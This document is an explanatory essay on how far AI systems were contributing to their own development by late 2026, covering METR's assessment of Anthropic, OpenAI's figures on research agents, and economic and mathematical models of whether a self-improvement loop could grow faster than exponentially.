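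Ramez Naam offers a similar scale in a September 2026 essay. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. In Types 2 to 4, AI has increasing autonomy, but each round of improvement is still harder than the last. Type 5 is a runaway loop to superintelligence, which would require accelerating returns. Naam saw real progress on the first two types, since AI helps researchers and engineers, and powerful models can train and improve smaller ones. He saw no clear evidence of Type 3, despite some strong claims by Alibaba, and certainly none of Type 4.

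To close the loop, an improvement has to reach the next model that does research. If a large model trains a better small model, but the small model only answers customers' questions, the system that does the improving is no better than before.

Naam's scale combines how much of the work AI does with whether the returns accelerate, but one doesn't determine the other. A fully closed loop could slow down, as in the example of 10, 5 and 2.5 points, and progress can speed up while people are still needed at every stage. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

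### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can contribute to its own development in at least three ways, which Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, architectures and data, which improve the next model as soon as someone trains it. In the chip-design loop, AI designs better processors, which a factory then has to make. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and the equipment inside them.

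The software loop is the fastest, because a new training method is a code change that can spread through a company in a day. A new chip takes much longer to design, test and manufacture, and a new factory takes years to build. But even a closed software loop would run on chips that people had made and installed, and it would need many of them for experiments as well as the final training run.

Some feedback already exists outside software. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had simplified an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming Google AI chip. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important component of Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Almost all the 2026 evidence from inside AI companies is about the software loop.

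### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, is the most detailed outside look at that loop. METR's staff worked on it with Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to the long extracts that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, they had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, figures for spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few of their data requests.

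METR found that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's staff wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

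Choosing different units for the index would change both growth rates by the same factor, so their ratio would still be 1.9. The ratio would be misleading only if a point near the top of the scale meant more or less than a point lower down.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Outsiders who track only released models will tend to notice an acceleration late.

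AI's share of this speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If progress rose from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, AI would have added 0.72 and other causes 0.18. Other causes alone would have raised the rate to about 1.2, and AI would have multiplied that by about 1.6. METR thinks other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

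METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation. But a company can also speed up progress by hiring more researchers, buying more data and spending more on experiments. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. He also points out that Anthropic was catching up with the leading models, which is often easier than improving on them.

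METR acknowledged a related problem, that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look more impressive. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR also cautioned that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not to messy ones. The estimate could also be too low, since automating more of the research could speed it up further.

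Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. So the study found considerable feedback, but the loop was still open. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it gathered more evidence.

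The public has to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

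Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the hidden data. The 80% figure is much closer to an informed guess than the 1.9 figure, which has a published interval and a stated method.

### Anthropic's own numbers

Anthropic has reported some much larger figures for itself. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company said that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote most of the code, while the engineer directed and reviewed the work. Anthropic added that the figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies at least a doubling of researchers' output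 if the new code is as good as the old. Some colleagues dispute that conclusion.

Anthropic staff gave even higher estimates in informal Slack polls in October. Users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double what staff had estimated a few months earlier, when using Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a gain for one employee isn't the same as a gain for the company.

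METR had good reason to be cautious. In an experiment in early 2025, it randomly decided whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI on each of their tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In February 2026, METR estimated from a later round that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning programmers and 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included no effect. The true gain could be much higher, because programmers who relied heavily on AI tended to stay out of the experiment or leave out the tasks best suited to AI. These results show that people are bad at estimating their own speed-up, but they predate the models that Anthropic's staff were describing, so they don't show what the speed-up is now.

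Anthropic's formal risk assessments were more conservative than its staff. In February 2026 the company relied partly on an employee survey, and METR objected that the sample was small and the framing poor. By August, Anthropic judged that AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga (2026). It also lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR reviewed a private version of the August report and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

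Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Naam describes as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. After METR's November study, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. A company could double its pace while still needing people at every stage, so crossing the threshold wouldn't mean the loop had closed.

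Anthropic was far from having a closed loop. Naam reports that, according to another of its charts, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completed none of them autonomously.

### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how often its agents can finish research tasks without help. Its first report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026), grouped the tasks that its researchers gave to agents by how long a person would need for them. According to Naam's essay, the agents succeeded without human intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes.

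That is a modest success rate for very short tasks. If an agent had to complete ten such tasks in a row, with independent failures and no retries, it would succeed 22% of the time. In practice agents can retry, and many mistakes in research code show up when the code runs. But Naam is right that an autonomous research programme would have to complete many tasks in sequence, some of which would take people weeks or months.

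OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security reports that agents contributed at most stages of research but seldom did high-level planning, so the word "intern" fits fairly well.

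The November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives success rates for longer tasks in March and October. The last two rows are rough estimates made by fitting METR's formula for time horizons to those rates, taking about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range. They are not OpenAI's own figures.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
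| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

In seven months, the length of task that agents completed half the time more than doubled, while the length they completed 80% of the time hardly changed. The 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data, so they could easily be wrong, but the October figure matches Naam's adjusted estimate of 16 minutes. If these numbers are right, agents are getting much better at longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. That helps a researcher who can check the output and discard the failures much more than it helps a closed loop.

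OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so some of the change in success rates may not reflect better agents. If researchers learned to choose tasks that agents do well, success rates would rise even with the same model, but the rates would understate how much the agents had improved if researchers started delegating harder tasks.

Agents' abilities are also uneven within AI research. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. So even coding, supposedly language models' strongest skill, includes work at which they usually fail. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% on communication tasks and 58% on analytical ones.

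Even so, OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. In October, the median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices. Researchers ran an average of 5.7 agent-workdays each per day, 11 times as many as in May. These figures measure effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment still adds a full workday to the total.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a team willing to lose at most 40% of its people must believe the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. The same calculation for computing power gives 1.4. These answers are hypothetical too, but asking people what they would give up seems to produce much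 smaller numbers than asking how much faster they feel.

Progress in OpenAI's models has sped up less than in Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of the capability index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). The first rate is only 1.2 times the second, and the periods overlap. Different companies' versions of the index may not be strictly comparable, but such a small speed-up at a company that uses agents this heavily is a reason not to treat a 1.9-fold speed-up as typical.

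Google DeepMind published a chart of success by task length with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam used the chart to estimate a nine-minute horizon for Google. It covers only one period, so it can't show whether the company's agents are improving. It also doesn't show how much they speed up the research as a whole.

### Where the ideas come from

Perhaps the most informative part of OpenAI's November update is what its researchers said when asked who had come up with the core ideas behind its latest models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the researchers working on pretraining said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae describes one researcher who credited Codex with key insights and another who had the main idea but couldn't get it to work well until Codex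 suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

Two cases are a small sample, and people can't always tell where an idea came from in a long conversation. Still, the cases show a change from one model to the next in coming up with ideas, the part of research where people's advantage seemed most secure. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep that advantage for long.

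People also still do much of the judging. iXBT reports that OpenAI's staff think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and at assessing code, data and scientific writing. According to TechRadar, agents struggle to plan experiments, and work that looks complete can contain mistakes that people have to correct. Some researchers complain of "AI slop" that they have to check closely before trying anything at a larger scale. In a closed loop, a false result that nobody caught would become the basis for the next experiment.

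METR took a similar view of Anthropic. By McCandlish's summary, it concluded that the most important advances in training models still depended on people.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic argues that progress could compound even if people still supply the major ideas. It says most of the work between those ideas is incremental and Claude already does it well, so people would make only a small percentage of the decisions, those about direction. If so, research could speed up a lot, but the loop would stay open because each round would have to wait for those decisions.

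### Why these findings don't contradict each other

The speed-ups in this evidence range from about 1.2 times, on OpenAI's index, to 12 times, in the polls of Anthropic's staff. Much of the disagreement comes from conflating how quickly models improve, how much faster employees work, how much the AI can do alone, and who has the ideas.

Suppose a research project takes a researcher ten days: one to choose an idea, five to write code, three to wait for a training run, and one to work out what the results mean. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, those five days shrink to about ten hours (counting 24 hours to the day). The whole project then takes about 5.4 days, so the company completes projects 1.8 times as fast.

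With these invented numbers, the researcher can truthfully report a twelvefold speed-up in coding. If each project contributes as much to the next model as before, the capability index will rise almost twice as fast. Yet the AI has completed no project on its own and had none of the ideas. A company where training runs take up most of the time would gain much less from the same AI, perhaps too little to notice in a trend.

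Measured autonomy also depends heavily on how a company divides up its work. OpenAI counted many tasks that its agents completed alone, while Anthropic's chart had none, probably because OpenAI counted smaller pieces of work. An agent could finish half the pieces of a project alone, and the project as a whole would still count as AI assisting a person.

Faster benchmark progress also doesn't require AI to invent anything. Suppose a researcher has ten equally promising ideas, and AI lets them test four in the time it used to take to test two. The researcher will then find good ideas twice as quickly. This works only while people have more promising ideas than they can test.

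### How closed the loop is in December 2026

AI now contributes enough to its successors that it probably has a noticeable effect on at least one company's rate of progress. This is the kind of feedback Good had in mind, though the process still depends on people. According to METR, the effect at Anthropic comes mainly from AI assisting researchers. At OpenAI, agents finish almost half of the tasks that take people two to four hours, so they are partway between assisting researchers and dependably completing whole research tasks. No company has shown an AI running the research process, and as far as public evidence shows, nobody has closed the loop in which AI builds its own successors with no human step.

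People do the smallest share of the work in writing code and watching experiments, and the largest in choosing directions and judging whether a result is real. They also still supply the chips. A single percentage for the whole loop would be misleading, because automating 95% of the tasks doesn't close the loop if the process still has to wait for people to do the other 5%.

The loop could close sooner than the word "open" suggests. The companies' strongest models are unreleased, and Anthropic has withheld most of the relevant evidence. At OpenAI, people supplied all the core ideas for one model, and only two months later some core ideas were credited partly to AI for the first time. More code or more agents would be weak evidence that the loop had closed. It would be much stronger evidence if a company's researchers stopped choosing experiments and correcting results for several months,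 and the next model still improved as much as the last one had.

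## How feedback could make growth faster than exponential

While people do the research, an AI company can speed up only by hiring more of them, buying them more chips or giving them better tools. If AI does the research, each improvement to the AI also improves the researcher, so the speed of progress depends on how far progress has already gone. Most attempts to model this start from one equation:

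dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's ability on some scale, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, k sets the speed at the start, and r is the growth exponent. When A doubles, that speed is multiplied by 2^r. If r is 0, the speed never changes, and if r is 1, it doubles when A doubles.

### Growth below, at and above an exponent of 1

To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^r and add up the changes from the start to time t. If A starts at 1 and r isn't 1, the result is

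A(t) = [1 − (r − 1)kt]^(−1/(r − 1))

If r is exactly 1, the solution is the ordinary exponential, A(t) = e^(kt).

When r is below 1, the bracket gets bigger over time and A grows as a power of t, which any exponential eventually overtakes. An r of 0 gives a straight line, and an r of 0.5 gives growth with the square of time. When r is above 1, the bracket shrinks instead, and A becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at

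t* = 1/(k(r − 1))

That date is a finite-time singularity. The table uses k = 0.69 per year, so A doubles every year when r is 1.

| r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.9 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 20 | none |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | none |
| 1.1 | 2.05 | 4.4 | 70 | 135,000 | year 14.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 10.6 | | | year 2.9 |
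| 2 | 3.3 | | | | year 1.4 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, so infinitely many of them fit into 2.9 years.

People often call super-exponential growth a "steepening exponential", which is confusing because an ordinary exponential already steepens on a linear scale. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year grows by 1 in the first year and by 512 in the tenth. In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate also rises, so the line bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale.

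The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), writes that he isn't sure anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The formula must fail before the singularity, but it can fit well for a long time first. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an r of 2. Population growth slowed in the late twentieth century, long before the formula would have reached infinity, but until then the formula fit the history much better than an exponential would have.

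### Where the exponent comes from

So far r is just a number. Research economics gives it a meaning. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ covers what economists call stepping on toes. Two teams may have the same idea, and large groups are hard to coordinate, so doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the output. With λ at 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double it. The exponent β covers fishing out, which means that people find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work. If L stays fixed and β is above zero, growth is slower than exponential.

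AI changes this because software can add to L. Let C be the computing power available for running AI researchers and A the efficiency of their software. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = CA. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

and if C stays fixed, this has the same form as the first equation, with

r = 1 + λ − β

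Growth is therefore super-exponential when λ is greater than β. For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.2. When A doubles, the larger AI workforce does 1.52 times as much research, but each further percentage point of improvement takes only 1.32 times as much research. The next doubling therefore takes 87% as long as the previous one.

An explosion can thus happen even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the workforce grows fast enough to compensate. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a model by the economists Garicano and Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but it shows only that β is above zero, and whether an explosion happens depends on how β compares with λ.

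The letter r can confuse anyone who reads further. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), use it for the ratio λ/β, as do several other researchers. This ratio is above 1 exactly when the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, is above 1, so the threshold is the same, but the values differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. Halving both λ and β leaves the ratio at 1.5 but lowers the exponent to 1.1, which moves the singularity from year 7 to year 14 with the k used in the table. Below, "the ratio" always means λ/β.

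In this derivation, A is the efficiency of the software, so the model describes a growing number of AI researchers whose intelligence stays fixed. Ord calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI are less sure that leaving out intelligence understates growth. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would have little effect on the world. If A stood for intelligence instead, each gain might help research far more, but intelligence has probably grown more slowly than efficiency, and nobody has good data on either effect.

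### Estimates of the ratio

Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings follow. The threshold is the point at which each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

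Researchers can estimate the ratio before AI takes over the work, by comparing how quickly software has improved with how quickly the research effort behind it has grown. These are the central estimates that Eth and Davidson collected, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Area | Doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
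| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson put the most weight on the estimate for computer vision, which has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate of 4 for the median algorithm is very rough. It comes from dividing the algorithm's 28% yearly efficiency gain by the yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, which was about 7%.

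They then raise their estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run, and by perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. Because the past gains happened while computing power was growing, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips. All three adjustments are judgement calls, and each is larger than the margin by which computer vision exceeds the threshold. The data alone give much weaker support for an explosion than the range of 1 to 4 suggests.

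Ho and Whitfill also find problems with the data. A common measure of research effort is the number of papers in a field, but ideas cross between fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, shortcuts between layers that became popular through computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that work.

They therefore tried a different measure, the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing power about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. In continuous growth rates, those are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. About two thirds of research spending goes on computing power, so they give it two thirds of the weight. Research input then grew at

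⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 = 1.15

and the ratio works out at 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. That is almost exactly on the threshold. It may also be too low, because OpenAI benefited from academic research, and academic inputs probably grew more slowly.

### How much progress comes from better algorithms

The estimate also depends heavily on how fast software improves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so that a developer needs only a sixth as much computing power to match the previous year's results. Sixfold growth is a continuous rate of 1.79. With the inputs unchanged, this rate raises the ratio from 0.96, where the loop is just too weak, to 1.56, where it is comfortably strong enough.

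A recent statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also suggests rapid software progress. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders who overestimate a model's training compute will underestimate how much its software contributed to its abilities.

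This matters because the software loop can speed up only the part of progress that comes from software. If bigger training runs had produced nearly all the gains, better ideas from AI researchers would have added little until someone built more data centres. Kaplan's account removes that objection, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even if better algorithms produced most of the progress, researchers may have needed enormous numbers of chips to find them.

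### Whether experiments need more chips

The step from Jones's equation to a runaway loop assumed that research needs only labour. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and most tests run on the same scarce chips. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay from the GPT-4 period, guessed that automation might multiply the research workforce by a hundred while the computing power for experiments stayed limited.

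Ho and Whitfill put this into the model. If K is the computing power for experiments, they take research input as

K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

With K fixed, a thousand times as much AI labour yields only ten times as much research input. This replaces λ with λ/3 in the loop and cuts the ratio to a third, so 0.96 becomes 0.32 and computer vision's 1.4 becomes 0.47. All of Ho and Whitfill's own estimates fall below 1. Even the sixfold figure for algorithms would give only 0.52, and software would have to improve about 32-fold a year to bring the ratio back to 1.

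That formula assumes labour can make up for some of the missing experiments. If it can't, research can grow only as fast as the supply of chips, and no value of λ/β produces an explosion.

Eth and Davidson's best reply is that more efficient software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If an algorithm lets a laptop train a model as good as GPT-3, everyone with a laptop can run experiments on that scale. If the compute needed for a useful experiment falls in exact proportion to the gain in efficiency, the number of experiments rises with A, just as the number of AI researchers does, and the whole penalty disappears.

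The dispute therefore comes down to how large a useful experiment has to be. If a test on a small model reliably predicts the result on a large one, a fixed supply of chips isn't much of an obstacle. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop a run once its result is clear and analyse each result more thoroughly. But if many ideas work at one size and fail at another, researchers will have to keep testing near the size of the best models, and the computing power needed for each test won't fall.

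Past progress may also overstate the strength of the software loop. Each time computing power grew, researchers could look for ideas that worked only at the new scale, where the easy ones had not yet been found. With a fixed supply of chips, these new ideas would stop coming. Eth and Davidson accept this, which is partly why they lowered their range.

A company could settle some of this with experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. They also suggest testing how often ideas that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which is expensive because it requires large runs.

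### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is just strong enough, that is between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed chips. Naam calls the estimate tentative and expects to revise it as better data come in.

One of his reasons is that AI's activity has grown much faster than the research it produces. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If output grows as a power of input, those figures imply an exponent of about 0.1, so doubling the output would take roughly a thousand times as much input. If this exponent measured λ, it would severely weaken the feedback loop. It probably doesn't, because the supply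 of chips limits the number of experiments however many tokens the agents use, and the experiments may have become better. The gap between the two figures does fit Ho and Whitfill's view that labour can't easily replace computing power.

Naam also doubts that adding AI researchers helps as much as modellers assume. In a 2026 paper he discusses, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In Jones's notation that is a λ of about 1.4, although economists normally take 1 as the upper limit. Naam reports that in experiments with teams of agents, the gains on hard problems grew at best with the logarithm of the number of agents, so each tenfold increase in agents helped no more than the one before. With returns like these, any positive β eventually makes growth slower than exponential.

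But those experiments mostly measure how well many agents solve one problem together. A research programme has thousands of separate questions that agents can work on in parallel. Naam says that independent jobs can scale linearly and that extra agents are useful for speed. His evidence is stronger against the idea that many of today's models working together would produce the rare conceptual breakthroughs he thinks a runaway loop would need. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, with about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. The result is striking, but without a comparable run using 100 agents, we can't tell how much the other 9,900 added.

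On balance, this evidence is against a runaway software loop on a fixed set of chips, mainly because of the experiments. It is much weaker evidence against rapid progress, for two reasons.

Progress can be fast while it fizzles. Eth and Davidson work out what would happen if software were doubling every month when AI took over the research. With a ratio of 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, so the first five would take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still become about 30 times as good in under a year. (With a ratio of 3, each would take 63% as long as the last, and the formula would reach infinity on day 81.)

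The supply of chips also isn't fixed. If computing power keeps growing at a steady rate, even a loop below the threshold raises the long-run growth rate. If Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.96 and their formula for experiments are both right, and computing power keeps growing 3.7-fold a year, growth in software efficiency would settle at about sixfold a year once AI supplied all the labour, up from threefold. That would be a large acceleration but not an explosion, and it would last only as long as someone kept paying for the chips.

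### Growth in steps

All these models treat improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI has to design a change, train or adjust a model, and test the result before the improvement can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He shows that the generation time determines whether a singularity is possible.

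If r is 2 and k is 1, the continuous equation starts from 1 and reaches infinity after one year. If instead each turn of the loop takes a year and adds A² to the current level, A, the level goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It grows very quickly but never reaches infinity, because by any given date the loop has turned a finite number of times and each turn has added a finite amount.

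The same holds if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum, such as a week or even a second. For a singularity, it has to approach zero, and quickly enough. If Tₙ is the length of turn n and ΔAₙ is what that turn adds, Ord's theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these are true:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

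If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many turns can finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains add up to a finite total, A can never exceed its starting level plus that total, however many turns there are. But if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many turns finish by some date, and A passes every finite level before that date.

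A singularity requires the turns to shrink fast enough that their total time is finite. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total has no limit, because the third and fourth together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. If they take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, the total is exactly one year.

The theorem has a surprising consequence, which is that faster turns can't be replaced by bigger ones. If the nth turn takes 1/n of a year, there is no singularity even if every turn multiplies A by 2^A. If it takes 1/n^1.01, there is one, even if the nth turn adds only 1/n. (It would come after about 101 years, so the difference matters more to mathematicians than to anyone planning for it.)

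Doubling time can shrink while generation time stays the same. In the example that adds A² every year, the fifth turn multiplies the level by 1,807, or nearly eleven doublings. The average doubling time has fallen to about a month, but the generation time is still a year. Growth is super-exponential if the doubling time keeps shrinking, but it can't produce a singularity unless the generation time shrinks too.

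Ord warns that data showing a rising growth rate can be misread. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after that, and so on. After a year it stands at 310 times its starting level, and in the second year it grows another 263,000-fold. The percentage rate keeps rising, so the growth is super-exponential. Yet the level in any month is finite, because it is the product of a finite list of numbers. The smooth version of this curve, e^(0.05t²) with t in months, is also finite at every date. Someone who assumed that dA/dt = kA^r would conclude from the rising rate that r was above 1, and would calculate the date of a singularity that this pattern never reaches.

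Even a continuous loop can grow faster than any ordinary exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, A grows as a double exponential. Ord suggests that this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows. He admits that this is a narrow case in continuous models, since even slight fishing out, where new ideas become harder to find, would end it. When the loop runs in steps, super-exponential growth without a singularity is the normal case.

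The correction has less effect on how high A might get. A process that passes three million in five steps would change the world long before anyone could tell whether it was heading for infinity. The correction is useful in practice because it points to generation time, which companies can measure. Ord proposes that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

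### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the clearest case of a shrinking generation time. Computer speeds had been doubling about every two years. If AI researchers running on those computers took over the work of making them faster, each doubling would also double the researchers' speed, so they would finish the next one in half the time. The doublings would take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years and so on, which adds up to 4 years.

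In the earlier equation, this example corresponds to r = 2, with no stepping on toes and no fishing out. That is far too generous, because real chip progress has needed more and more researchers and money. But the roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that a singularity doesn't require such large speed-ups. It still occurs if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. Ord's theorem uses the same sums.

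Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a quarter of a year, because the researchers have to wait for a factory or a training run:

| Speed compared with the start | Date without a floor | Date with a floor of 0.25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | year 2 | year 2 |
| 4 times | year 3 | year 3 |
| 8 times | year 3.5 | year 3.5 |
| 16 times | year 3.75 | year 3.75 |
| 32 times | year 3.875 | year 4 |
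| 64 times | year 3.94 | year 4.25 |
| 1,024 times | year 3.996 | year 5.25 |
| about 1 million times | year 3.999996 | year 7.75 |

The two histories are identical until year 3.75. After that, one reaches infinity within three months, while the other settles into ordinary exponential growth, doubling every quarter, or growing sixteenfold a year.

A quarter of a year is realistic for AI, since Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) puts the time to train a new leading model at about three months. Fine-tuning and other adjustments after the main training run take much less time.

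Companies can use more efficient algorithms to shorten training. Eth and Davidson imagine algorithms that make training 30 times as efficient. A company could use part of that gain to cut a two-month run to about 20 days and the rest to train the model with ten times as much effective computing power. If companies did something similar with every generation, training runs could keep getting shorter. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

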